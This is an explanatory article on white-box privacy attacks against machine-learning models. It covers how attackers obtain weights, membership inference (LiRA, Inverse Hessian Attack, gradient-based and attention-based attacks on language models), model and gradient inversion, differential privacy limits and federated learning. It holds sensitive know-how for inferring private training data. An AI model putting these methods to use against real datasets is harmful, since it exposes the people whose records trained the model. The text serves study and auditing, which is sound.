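# White-box access in privacy attacks on machine learning: how attackers obtain a model's weights and what the weights reveal

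## What it means for an attacker to have the model's weights

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data. If the data consists of medical records, photographs or private messages, someone who gets hold of the model may be able to work out something about the people in the data. Methods for doing this are called privacy attacks. Many of them make the strong assumption that the attacker knows the model's architecture (the layout of its layers and how they connect) and its weights, or parameters (the fitted numbers). Security researchers call this white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs.

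Researchers disagree about whether attackers can get a model's weights and whether having them helps. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) argues that real attackers usually have only black-box access, and that the best attack depends mainly on the size of the model's error on a record, which an outsider can often calculate without the weights. It therefore leaves white-box attacks out of its experiments. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) grant that white-box access is a very strong assumption, but defend it mainly as a way to test a system against the worst attacker it could face.

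### A model small enough to work by hand

Write a model as f(x; W), where x is an input record and W stands for all the weights. Logistic regression is about the simplest useful case. Suppose a hospital wants to predict from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, whether a patient will react badly to a drug. The model has three weights, w₁, w₂ and b, and its output is

f(x; W) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

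The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the output can serve as a probability. With w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −0.5 and b = 0, a patient with measurements (2, 1) has a weighted sum of 0.5 and an output of 0.62. That is above one half, so the model predicts "bad reaction". The inputs whose weighted sum is zero form a straight line called the decision boundary, where the label flips.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For classifiers, this is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. If this patient did react badly, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.48. A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero.

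The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. In logistic regression, if p is the output and y is the true label (1 or 0), the entries for w₁ and w₂ are (p − y)x₁ and (p − y)x₂, and the entry for b is p − y. Here p − y is −0.38, so the gradient is (−0.76, −0.38, −0.38). All three entries are negative, so raising any of the weights a little would lower the loss.

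Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, applies this over and over. It picks a small random batch of training records, adds up their gradients, and moves the weights a short step in the opposite direction:

new W = old W − η × (sum of the batch's gradients)

Here η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and a batch containing only this patient, the weights move to (0.576, −0.462, 0.038). The output rises to 0.67, the loss falls to 0.39, and the gradient on the patient's record shrinks to (−0.65, −0.33, −0.33).

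Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) set out to exploit this shrinkage in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*. Training keeps pushing the gradient on the training records towards zero, so an unusually small gradient on a record is a hint that the model was trained on it. They targeted deep neural networks, which have up to millions of weights arranged in layers, with each layer's output feeding the next. The loss, the gradient and the training rule work the same way in these networks.

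### Levels of access

Some black-box services return only the predicted label, as a spam filter does, while others return a confidence score for every label. An attacker with white-box access has f and W, and can therefore run the model privately and inspect any value inside it.

| Access | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can compute | For the patient above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | The top label for any input | Whether the model is right on a record whose true label is known; with many queries, roughly how far the record lies from the decision boundary | "Bad reaction" |
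| Confidence scores | The probability of each label | All of that, plus the loss on any record whose true label is known | 0.62, so a loss of 0.47 |
| White-box | The architecture and W | All of that without sending queries, plus every hidden layer's output and the gradient with respect to every weight | Also the gradient (−0.76, −0.38, −0.38) |

Different levels of access to a model can give an attacker similar information. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that in logistic regression a record's distance from the decision boundary is σ⁻¹(f(x; W)) divided by the length of the vector (w₁, w₂). The divisor is the same for every record, so ranking records by distance is as good as ranking them by score. An attacker who sees only labels can estimate the distance by altering the input until the label changes, though this takes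 many queries.

The toy model also removes the difference between the second row and the third. Its gradient depends only on the record x, the true label y and the score p, so anyone who knows these can compute the gradient without seeing W. This doesn't work in a deep network, because nearly every entry of the gradient depends on hidden values or weights that a black-box attacker cannot observe. Experiments are needed to determine whether those extra numbers reveal anything new about the training data.

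Definitions of "grey-box" and "white-box" vary. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey that puts privacy attacks into a common formal language, uses "grey-box" for everything between black-box and white-box access, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. NIST's guide requires a white-box attacker to know the training data too, so it counts an attacker who has the weights but not the data as grey-box. That makes sense for attacks that try to fool a model, but it would be odd for privacy attacks, since an attacker who already has the training data has little left to infer. Privacy papers generally use "white-box" to mean access to the architecture and weights alone.

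### One set of weights, a series of them, and a gradient

An attacker who takes part in training may see many successive versions of the model's weights, which can be far more useful than the single set obtained by downloading the finished model.

In the single training step above, the weights moved by about (0.076, 0.038, 0.038). Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives 2 and 1, which are the patient's measurements. The change in the weights reveals the record, even though nobody sent it, because the change is the gradient times −η, and for one record in logistic regression the gradient is a multiple of the record itself. Recovering a record is much harder in real training, because batches hold many records and many steps may separate the versions of the weights an attacker sees. An attacker who has only the finished weights has no earlier version to subtract.

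There are cases in between, such as when a company fine-tunes a public model (trains it further) on its own sensitive data. Nasr and colleagues treat an attacker who has the model from both before and after fine-tuning as a small instance of the same thing.

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute the gradient on any record they already hold and use it to test a guess about that record. If another party computes a gradient on a secret record and transmits it, that gradient can help an attacker infer a record they have never seen. White-box access to a finished model does not include these transmitted gradients.

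### What a threat model has to specify

A threat model describes what the attacker can see, do and know. Nasr and colleagues classify threat models by three distinctions. The first is whether the attacker sees only the outputs or the whole model, and a single finished version or several. The second is whether the attacker is passive and only watches, or is active and tampers with training, for instance by submitting altered weight updates that make other people's records easier to detect. The third is what the attacker knows about the data, which ranges from a list of some actual members of the training set to a collection of similar records whose membership is unknown.

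The term "white-box" specifies only part of the first choice. Two papers can both use it even if the attacker in one starts with half the answers and the attacker in the other starts with none. The three choices are not fully independent in practice, since an attacker needs some role in training to tamper with it, but a result means little unless the paper specifies all three.

### What the attacks try to find out

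Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. This can expose private information when the training set is sensitive. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on cancer patients' records to link their physical measurements to their reactions to a drug. An attacker who has a person's measurements cannot use the model to diagnose cancer directly, but if the attacker can show that the person's record was used in training, they learn that the person has cancer.

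Model inversion uses a trained model to reconstruct a typical input from some class, or to fill in a missing attribute of a record. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes the best-known demonstration. Given only a person's name and access to a face-recognition model, the attack searched for the image that the model matched to that name with the highest confidence. The resulting face was blurry but recognisable. With the simplest of the three models tested, skilled human judges used it to pick the right person out of a line-up close to 95% of the time.

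Each class in that model was one person, so an image typical of a class resembled that person. The same search on a model that sorts pictures into cats and lorries would at best produce a generic cat or lorry. NIST's guide says that model inversion recovers class representatives and cannot directly reconstruct the training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, uses the term more broadly, for reconstruction from outputs, gradients or embeddings.

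Gradient inversion is a separate attack in which the attacker starts with a gradient or weight update shared during training and works back to the records that produced it. The division sum above is the smallest possible case. Deep networks don't allow such a division, so *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) used a numerical search that starts from random data and adjusts it until its gradient matches the shared one. In one test on a language model, the search started from a string of nonsense words and, after 30 rounds, had recovered a sentence from a conference's call for submissions, correct except for capital letters.

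### When a correct inference counts as leakage

An attacker can use a model to learn something true about a person without learning anything about the model's training data. Fredrikson and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attack guesses a patient's genetic marker from the dose and the rest of the patient's record. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) raises a general objection to treating such guesses as breaches. If genes are correlated with symptoms or doses, a model that has captured the correlation allows the same inference about everyone in the population, including people whose data its makers never had. Preventing that inference would require a model that has learned nothing useful.

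Nasr and colleagues define leakage as what an attacker can learn about the training records from the model but could not have inferred from other models trained on other data from the same population. Under this definition, what any competent model of that population would reveal counts as usefulness rather than a loss of privacy.

In another experiment, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked decision trees (models that classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions) on BigML, an online service that let customers download models. The downloads included a count of the training records that had followed each path through the tree. Using those counts, the attack inferred sensitive survey answers with no false positives for people known to be in the training data. Its precision was significantly worse for everyone else. This difference between members and non-members indicates leakage, and the warfarin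 attack alone does not show one.

### Measuring success

Most membership attacks give each record a score and flag every record above some threshold as a member. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. If an attack flags 60 of 100 members and 40 of 100 non-members, the rates are 60% and 40%, and the attack classifies 60% of the 200 records correctly.

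A stricter threshold lowers both rates. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

An attack's average accuracy can badly misrepresent the threat it poses. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* with the simplest attack, which flags records with a low loss as members. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and held back another 25,000 as non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most accurate.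 When they allowed it to flag no more than 0.1% of non-members, it found no members. A likely reason is that the pictures with the lowest loss are easy ones, which the classifier would get right whether or not it had trained on them.

An attack that identifies one training-set member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC barely above 0.5, even though it exposes the members it identifies. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats that figure as a primary measure and AUC as a supplement.

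When few candidates are members, even an attack with a low false positive rate can flag mostly non-members. Suppose 100 of 100,000 candidates were in a hospital's training set. An attack that catches half of the members at a false positive rate of 1% would flag 50 members and 999 non-members. Much of the evidence on white-box attacks, including Nasr and colleagues' headline results, is reported as accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members, which can overstate how reliable a positive result would be when members are rare.

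### How weights reach an attacker

An attacker can obtain a model's weights in several ways. The owner may publish them, a practice that China has embraced, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Shipping a model inside an app or a device has much the same effect, as Salem and colleagues note. Weights can also be stolen. Fireworks AI, an American start-up, disclosed in November 2026 that intruders had reached incomplete model weights belonging to some of its customers, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. The intruders also reached some customers' datasets, and an attacker who has the training data has little need to infer it. In federated learning, participants keep their data and train a joint model by exchanging updates, so every participant ordinarily receives the weights. In model extraction, an attacker builds a copy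 of a model from its answers to queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) suggested that such a copy could then be used for privacy attacks that work better with white-box access. US security agencies accuse six China-based AI firms of using this kind of copying on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from American models, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. Federated learning and extraction deserve a closer look because neither requires a leak or a decision to publish.

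## Whether the weights reveal more than the model's answers

An attacker can use the weights to compute gradients and hidden values, but these are useful only if they help separate members from non-members. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) argued in *White-box vs Black-box* that this extra information adds nothing to the best possible membership inference attack.

### The argument that the loss is enough

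Training is partly random. It usually starts from random weights and goes through the records in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce two different models. Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore treat the finished weights W as a random draw. Their key premise is that the probability of drawing any particular W is proportional to

exp(−(1/T) × the sum of W's losses on the training records).

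Under this rule, training is more likely to produce weights that fit the data well, and the temperature T controls how much more likely. When T is close to zero, training almost always finds the weights with the lowest total loss. When T is large, the loss has less effect on which weights training finds.

Now suppose an attacker wants to know whether a record z was in the training set, and already knows all the other training records. Let p(W) be the probability of getting W by training on those other records alone. If z was in the training set too, the sum has one more term, ℓ(W, z), which is the loss on z. The probability of getting W is then

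p(W) × exp(−ℓ(W, z)/T) / C(z).

Here C(z) is the average of exp(−ℓ/T) on z over all the models that training on the other records could have produced. Dividing by C(z) makes the probabilities add up to one.

The evidence for membership is this probability divided by p(W), the probability of getting the same weights without z. The two copies of p(W) cancel, and with them goes everything about the weights except the loss on z. Taking logarithms gives

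log(evidence) = (τ(z) − ℓ(W, z)) / T, where τ(z) = −T log C(z).

The benchmark τ(z) is roughly the expected loss on z for a model that never trained on it. The best attack compares the actual loss with this benchmark, and a black-box attacker can get the actual loss from a confidence score.

To turn the evidence into a probability, the attacker adds the logarithm of the prior odds and applies the function σ from the hospital example. Suppose half of the candidates are members, T is 0.5, and the model's loss on z is 0.2. If models that never trained on z typically have a loss of 1.0, the log evidence is 1.6 and the probability of membership is 83%. If z is an easy record on which such models also typically have a loss of 0.2, the log evidence is zero and the probability stays at 50%. The simple attack that flags every low-loss record does so badly at low false positive rates because it uses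 the same benchmark for easy and hard records.

The black-box attacker in this argument still needs confidence scores, so the result doesn't extend to services that return only a label. The attacker also has to estimate τ(z), which in practice means training similar models on similar data. The argument applies most directly to an attacker who knows everything except whether z was in the training data. An attacker who doesn't know the other training records has to average over what they might be, and the weights could help with that.

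### How LiRA works

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) is the standard way to estimate such a benchmark for each record. It relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The test that catches the most members at a given false positive rate compares the probability of the observed model if the record was in the training set with its probability if the record was not. Nobody can calculate those probabilities for millions of weights at once, so LiRA compares the probabilities of a single number based on the model's confidence in the correct label. If Sablayrolles and colleagues are right, this shortcut loses no useful information.

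The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, 256 in most of the experiments, on random halves of a suitable dataset. Each candidate record ends up in the training data of half of them.
2. For one candidate, the attacker takes each shadow model's confidence p in the correct label and converts it to log-odds, φ = log(p/(1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas their log-odds roughly follow a bell curve.
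3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the log-odds from the models that trained on the record (the "in" models) and another to those from the models that didn't (the "out" models). Each curve needs only a mean and a variance.
4. The attacker queries the target model, finds the height of each curve at the observed log-odds, and divides the "in" height by the "out" height. If the ratio is above a threshold, the attacker flags the record as a member.

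Suppose the target model is 99.3% confident about a picture, which is a log-odds of 5. If the "in" models average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the "out" models average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the likelihood ratio is about 3.7 in favour of membership. For an easier picture on which the "out" models average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the same confidence gives a ratio of about 0.7, slight evidence against membership.

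Each part of the attack improves its results on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the simple loss attack identifies no members. Giving each record its own threshold raises the true positive rate to 1.7%, and using log-odds with fitted bell curves raises it to 5.6%. Querying the target with flipped and shifted copies of the picture, like those used in training, raises it to 8.4%. A version that needs less computation because it trains only "out" models still reaches 7.1%.

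On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, LiRA identified 27.6% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss attack again identified none. Their overall accuracies were much closer, at 82.6% for LiRA and 78.0% for the loss attack.

These figures depend heavily on how the owner trained the model. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) attacked models trained with stronger measures against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training records much more closely than new ones. On CIFAR-100, these measures cut LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 15.8% to 3.1%, while the model's accuracy on new pictures hardly changed (69.3% to 68.2%). They also made the attacker choose the threshold for flagging records using only shadow models, not the target's membership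 labels. With this threshold, on a CIFAR-10 model trained with the same measures, only about two thirds of the flagged records were members on average when members made up 1% of the candidates.

### Why ordinary training breaks the argument

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the premise about how training distributes the weights. The exponential formula describes a special training method that adds carefully scaled noise at every step while shrinking the learning rate towards zero. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the steps stay substantial in size, and the noise comes instead from the choice of records for each batch. That noise is stronger in some directions than in others, depending on how sharply the loss curves, so the chance of ending at a particular W depends on more than the total loss.

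The Hessian describes this curvature. It is a square table with one row and one column per weight, and each entry is the rate at which one entry of the gradient changes as one weight increases. With a single weight w, the Hessian is one number. If the loss is a parabola with curvature h and its lowest point at w*, the gradient at w is h × (w − w*). Dividing the gradient by h gives w − w*, the distance to the lowest point. With many weights, multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian gives both the distance and the direction.

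An attacker who has the weights W can check whether they are closer to where training would have settled with a record z in the data or without it. For example, in a model with one weight, training might move the weight towards 1.00 without z and towards 1.10 with it. If the actual weight is 1.08, which a black-box attacker cannot see, its squared distance is 0.0004 from 1.10 and 0.0064 from 1.00, so z was probably in the training set.

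The Inverse Hessian Attack of Suri and colleagues, or IHA, makes this comparison without retraining anything. Let g be the gradient of the loss on z, G the summed gradient on the other training records divided by n, n the number of training records, H the Hessian, η the learning rate and μ the momentum (the fraction of each training step that carries over into the next). Leaving out two terms that proved negligible, and a small correction for the penalty that training places on large weights, the score is

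ℓ(W, z)/(1 + μ) − (I₁ + I₂)/η,

where I₁ = ‖H⁻¹g‖²/n and I₂ = 2(H⁻¹G)·(H⁻¹g).

I₁ measures how strongly z pulls on the weights, and I₂ measures whether the other records pull in the same direction as z or the opposite one. Their sum is n times the difference between the two squared distances in the one-weight example. If z was in the training set, training should have stopped near a point where z's pull and that of the other records cancel. That makes I₂ negative enough to outweigh I₁, which raises the score. If z wasn't in the training set, the other records' gradients should roughly cancel among themselves, leaving I₂ near zero and I₁ positive.

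The experiments support this reading. On a reduced version of Purchase-100, a set of shopping records sorted into 100 classes, I₁ alone had an AUC of 0.591 and I₂ alone had 0.704. Together they reached 0.779, and adding the loss term raised this to 0.791. Combining I₁ and I₂ helped far more among the most confident guesses. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, I₁ identified 0.09% of members, I₂ 0.70%, and the two together 16.65%.

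### What the Inverse Hessian Attack can and cannot do

Suri and colleagues compared IHA with LiRA on the full Purchase-100 dataset, MNIST-Odd (handwritten digits classified as odd or even), and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). They measured true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Dataset | Target model | LiRA's AUC | IHA's AUC | LiRA's true positive rate | IHA's true positive rate |
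|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | Network with 32 hidden units | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| MNIST-Odd | Logistic regression | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| FashionMNIST | Network with 6 hidden units | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |

IHA, which uses the weights, clearly beat LiRA on Purchase-100, especially at the low false positive rate. An appendix gives LiRA's AUC there as 0.634, which would make IHA's lead slightly larger. The difference on FashionMNIST is smaller than the variation between models. LiRA beat IHA on MNIST-Odd, even though Suri and colleagues chose that task because it should fit the assumption behind IHA well. IHA's theory assumes that the loss is shaped like a parabola near its lowest point.

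LiRA also outperformed IHA on a deeper network trained on the reduced Purchase-100, with an AUC of 0.843 against 0.691. Changing a numerical setting that makes the Hessian easier to invert raised IHA's AUC to 0.768. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, IHA then identified 12.1% of members, compared with 9.1% for LiRA. But nobody yet knows how to choose that setting before running the attack.

IHA may outperform LiRA mostly because its user knows more about the data, with little help from the weights. This possibility supports the black-box position more strongly than the mixed results do. IHA needs every other record in the training set to calculate G, and its formula also requires the learning rate and other training settings. LiRA doesn't need those records.

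Suri and colleagues tested this by giving black-box attacks the same knowledge of the other records that IHA has. For each candidate record, they trained 100 models on everything except that one and compared the losses. The better of two such attacks reached an AUC of 0.737 on the reduced Purchase-100, below IHA's 0.791, so access to the weights does seem to help. But IHA still needs to know the other records. When it had only 90% of them, its AUC fell to 0.733, about level with LiRA's 0.743 on the same dataset.

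The two attacks also often identify different members. In a test on 500 members at a false positive rate of about 30%, LiRA and IHA each identified around 65%, but they gave the same result for only 44% of the members. Two independent attacks with those success rates would agree on about 54%. This is hard to explain if IHA is just a noisier measure of the loss.

The size of the Hessian is another obstacle, because it has an entry for every pair of weights. The Purchase-100 network has roughly 22,500 weights, so its Hessian has about 500 million entries. A network with 25 million weights would have a Hessian with over 600 trillion. An approximation that never writes out the Hessian performs almost identically on the small models, but it took 85 seconds per record, compared with 0.16 seconds for the exact method after 43 minutes of preparation.

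Suri and colleagues therefore offer IHA as a tool for auditors, who can get the data from the model's owner, rather than as a better attack for adversaries. Under its assumptions about the loss function, their theory shows that the best possible attack on models trained in the usual way needs more than black-box access. It doesn't show how much weaker black-box attacks are.

### Gradients from a fully trained classifier

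Nasr and colleagues took a more direct approach that avoids the Hessian. For each record, they fed the target model's gradients, hidden-layer outputs, final output and loss into a second neural network, which learned from examples to predict membership. One target was a publicly available DenseNet image classifier that someone else had trained on CIFAR-100. It classified 82% of new images correctly, so it had done more than memorise its training data.

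The attack using gradients identified membership correctly 74.3% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. For the black-box attack on the same model, the paper gives an accuracy of 54.5% in its introduction, barely better than guessing, but 67.7% in its table of results. The advantage of white-box access is therefore either about 20 percentage points or under 7. The higher black-box figure fits better with the rest of the paper, because the table also lists 67.7% for an attack using hidden-layer outputs, and the paper explains that these outputs add essentially nothing to a black-box attack.

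Across the five targets in that table, gradients improved on the black-box attack by 0.9 to 6.6 points, and hidden-layer outputs improved on it by at most 0.4. Nasr and colleagues explain that the early layers pick out simple features common to all pictures, and that whatever the later layers reveal about membership is already in the final output.

In their results for AlexNet, an older image classifier, the attack was 75.1% accurate using the last layer's gradient, and adding the gradients and outputs of all the other layers raised this only to 75.18%. In a classifier of this type, the last layer's gradient is the error in the output multiplied by the outputs of the layer before, just as the hospital model's gradient was (p − y) times the patient's measurements. An attacker who has both layers' outputs and the true label could therefore compute it. Some of the gain from using gradients may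 come from presenting the same information in a form that is easier for the attack network to use.

The black-box attack in this comparison was also weak by later standards. It lacked the separate benchmark for each record that lets LiRA catch members at low false positive rates. LiRA's accuracy of 82.6% on CIFAR-100 cannot be fairly compared with Nasr and colleagues' lower white-box figure, because the targets were too different. Carlini and colleagues attacked a network that had trained on half as many pictures and classified only 60% of new ones correctly. Even the simple loss attack was right 78% of the time against it.

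Suri and colleagues treat the gradient attack as one that LiRA has beaten. The evidence for this is thin, because none of the eight earlier attacks that Carlini and colleagues re-ran used gradients. Carlini and colleagues also list how useful gradients are at low false positive rates as an open question. In a literature review, Jebreel and colleagues write that white-box access sometimes brings marginal gains, and that a record's final loss is the strongest single predictor of membership.

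A fair test would run a gradient attack and LiRA on the same well-trained network, give both attackers the same knowledge, and compare their true positive rates at a 0.1% false positive rate. Nasr and colleagues' attack instead learned from 25,000 known members, half of the DenseNet's training set. Gradients probably help somewhat against image classifiers, but there is little reason to rely on the 20-point figure. The same study found larger effects when an attacker sees many versions of a model during federated training.

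### Language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss on a passage depends on the probability it assigned to each token. Membership inference on these models often tests whether a particular article or book was in the training data. LiRA is hard to apply because training even a few dozen shadow models of this size is extremely expensive, so black-box attacks usually don't use it. Many of these attacks do little better than guessing when members and non-members come from the same source, which leaves more room for access to the weights to improve the results.

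Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, used the weights to push the model away from a candidate answer and measure how it reacted. Their attack runs as follows:

1. It gives the model a question and records the loss on the start of the answer, the model's raw score for it, and one number summarising the last hidden layer.
2. It changes the weights by one small step that increases the loss on that answer, the opposite of a training step.
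3. It takes the same measurements again, along with the distance that the hidden layer's values have moved.
4. It passes these seven numbers to a logistic regression that has learned from examples of known members and non-members.

In one comparison, G-Drift and six other attacks were tested with the same questions on the same three models, which have between one and four billion weights. The table shows the range of AUCs across the three models for G-Drift, for the strongest of the other attacks (Min-k%, which uses the probabilities of the least likely tokens), and for PETAL, which uses only the text the model produces.

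| Attack | Access | WikiMIA | World Facts | Real Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETAL | Output text | 0.52–0.56 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.56–0.58 |
| Min-k% | Token probabilities | 0.84–0.85 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.83–0.88 |
| G-Drift | Weights | 0.96–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |

These numbers come from an easy test. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the member questions to make it memorise them. The non-members were questions about events after the model's original training, or questions paired with plausible but wrong answers. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France will respond differently to "Paris" and "Lyon" even if neither question-and-answer pair was in its training data. Some of the AUC may therefore measure whether an answer is true or familiar. Nasr and colleagues' definition of leakage would exclude that part, because any competent model would reveal it.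 Running the attack on the same models before fine-tuning would show how large that part is.

The push, which changes the model's weights, also contributes less than the attack's name suggests. On WikiMIA with the smallest model, removing every measurement taken after the push lowered the AUC only from 0.960 to 0.950. Removing the summaries of the hidden layer, from both before and after the push, lowered it to 0.904. Most of the signal was therefore present before the weights changed, and much of the white-box advantage came from seeing inside the model. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, found that hidden layers add nothing, but the data are too different to conclude that language models are the reason.

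Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, studied attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the next one. They expected passages from the training data to produce attention that was more focused and more consistent from layer to layer. They also measured how much the attention patterns shifted when they deleted or replaced tokens, and trained a classifier on these measurements. Against Llama2-13b, an open-weight model with 13 billion weights, the attack reached an AUC of 0.996 on short WikiMIA passages and identified 87.9% of the training passages at a false positive rate of 1%.

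This model had not been fine-tuned to memorise the test passages, as the models in the G-Drift experiments had, so the result is more relevant to real models. But WikiMIA, in its original form, takes its members from older Wikipedia pages and its non-members from pages about events after the models' training data ended. A classifier given hundreds of measurements may learn to recognise recent topics. Ranjan and colleagues report that much of the apparent success of earlier attacks came from such date differences, and that accuracy often fell to near guessing when researchers removed them.

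Zaree and colleagues also used MIMIR, a benchmark that draws members and non-members from the same collection of text. They tested a model with 1.4 billion weights on the benchmark's computer code and measured how far apart the scores of members and non-members lay, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The best attention measurement scored 0.70, and six black-box attacks scored between 0.51 and 0.56. This is better evidence that attention holds extra information, but the comparison favors the white-box attack because they picked the best of many attention measurements after seeing the results, while each black-box attack had a single score.

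White-box attacks on language models clearly beat the black-box attacks that researchers have compared them with. As with image classifiers, they may not beat the best possible black-box attack, but here doubts about the test data are more serious than doubts about the black-box baseline.

### A limit that applies to every attacker

An owner who worries that someone will invent a better white-box attack can choose a training procedure that limits all of them. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record can change the probabilities of a procedure's results only slightly. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible weights,

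P(W is in S after training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(W is in S after training on D′) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection. The term δ, which owners normally set very close to zero, allows for a small failure of the main guarantee.

The limit on membership inference follows in a few lines. Take any attack that examines W and answers "member" or "non-member" for a record z. Let S be all the weights for which it answers "member", let D be a training set that contains z, and let D′ be the same set without z. The probability that W is in S after training on D is the attack's true positive rate. The same probability after training on D′ is its false positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

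true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

The derivation does not restrict what the attacker calculates from W, so it covers gradients, Hessians and methods nobody has thought of yet. It also covers black-box attackers, since W determines every answer they see. Even an attacker who knows all the other training records cannot exceed the bound, because the definition compares two training sets that are identical apart from z. The bound holds for each record, so it also holds for averages over many records.

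If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ near zero, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most about 0.27% of members. If 100 of 100,000 candidates were in a hospital's training set, the attacker would flag about 100 non-members and, on average, at most 0.27 members. LiRA identified 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100 at the same false positive rate, which would be possible under such a guarantee only if ε were at least 5.6.

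The usual way to get this guarantee is to shrink any record's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, then add random noise to the batch's total gradient at each training step. In the hospital example, a limit of 0.5 would shrink the patient's gradient from (−0.76, −0.38, −0.38) to about (−0.41, −0.20, −0.20), and the noise would make it hard to tell whether the total included it.

The noise makes models less accurate, and handling each record's gradient separately slows training. Jebreel and colleagues give both as reasons why few real systems use this protection. Owners can recover accuracy by accepting a larger ε, but the bound weakens quickly. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it allows an attacker to catch up to 5.5% of members when ε = 4, and nearly all of them when ε = 8. Weak guarantees may still be useful in practice, since Carlini and colleagues report preliminary evidence that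 training with an ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee can stop LiRA at low false positive rates. However, that evidence covers only LiRA, and an attacker with the weights may have a stronger attack.

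## What each party in federated learning can see

An attacker who joins or runs federated learning normally doesn't need to steal the weights. But the server, a participant and an outsider see different things, and some of what they see reveals more than a finished model does.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google. They had phones in mind, where typed messages and photographs make good training data but are too private or too bulky to collect. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats the same round many times:

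1. The server picks some of the participants at random and sends them the current weights, called the global weights.
2. Each chosen participant trains the model on its own data, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent.
3. Each participant sends its new weights back to the server. Sending only the change from the old weights amounts to the same thing.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each participant in proportion to its number of records. The result is the next set of global weights.

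If a hospital with 3,000 records trains with one that has 1,000, the larger hospital's weights make up three quarters of the average.

In the simplest version, each participant takes one gradient step per round, using all its data. Averaging the new weights is then the same as averaging the gradients and taking a single step. Participants usually take many local steps per round, because communication is the main constraint. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, the extra steps cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

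The averaging also explains why participants need the weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged the networks' weights. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Participants therefore have to start each round from the same weights, which the server sends them.

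### Who holds what

| Party | Global weights | Individual updates | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Every round | Every participant's | Yes |
| Participant | Every round it takes part in | Only its own | Yes, from the change in the global weights |
| Outsider with the finished model | The final set | None | No |

How much a participant sees also depends on the size of the group. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes training across devices, where the server picks hundreds or thousands of phones per round, from training across organisations such as hospitals, where it picks perhaps five to ten. A hospital would normally take part in every round and see the global weights from each one, but a phone picked only once sees a single set and can't work out an average update from it.

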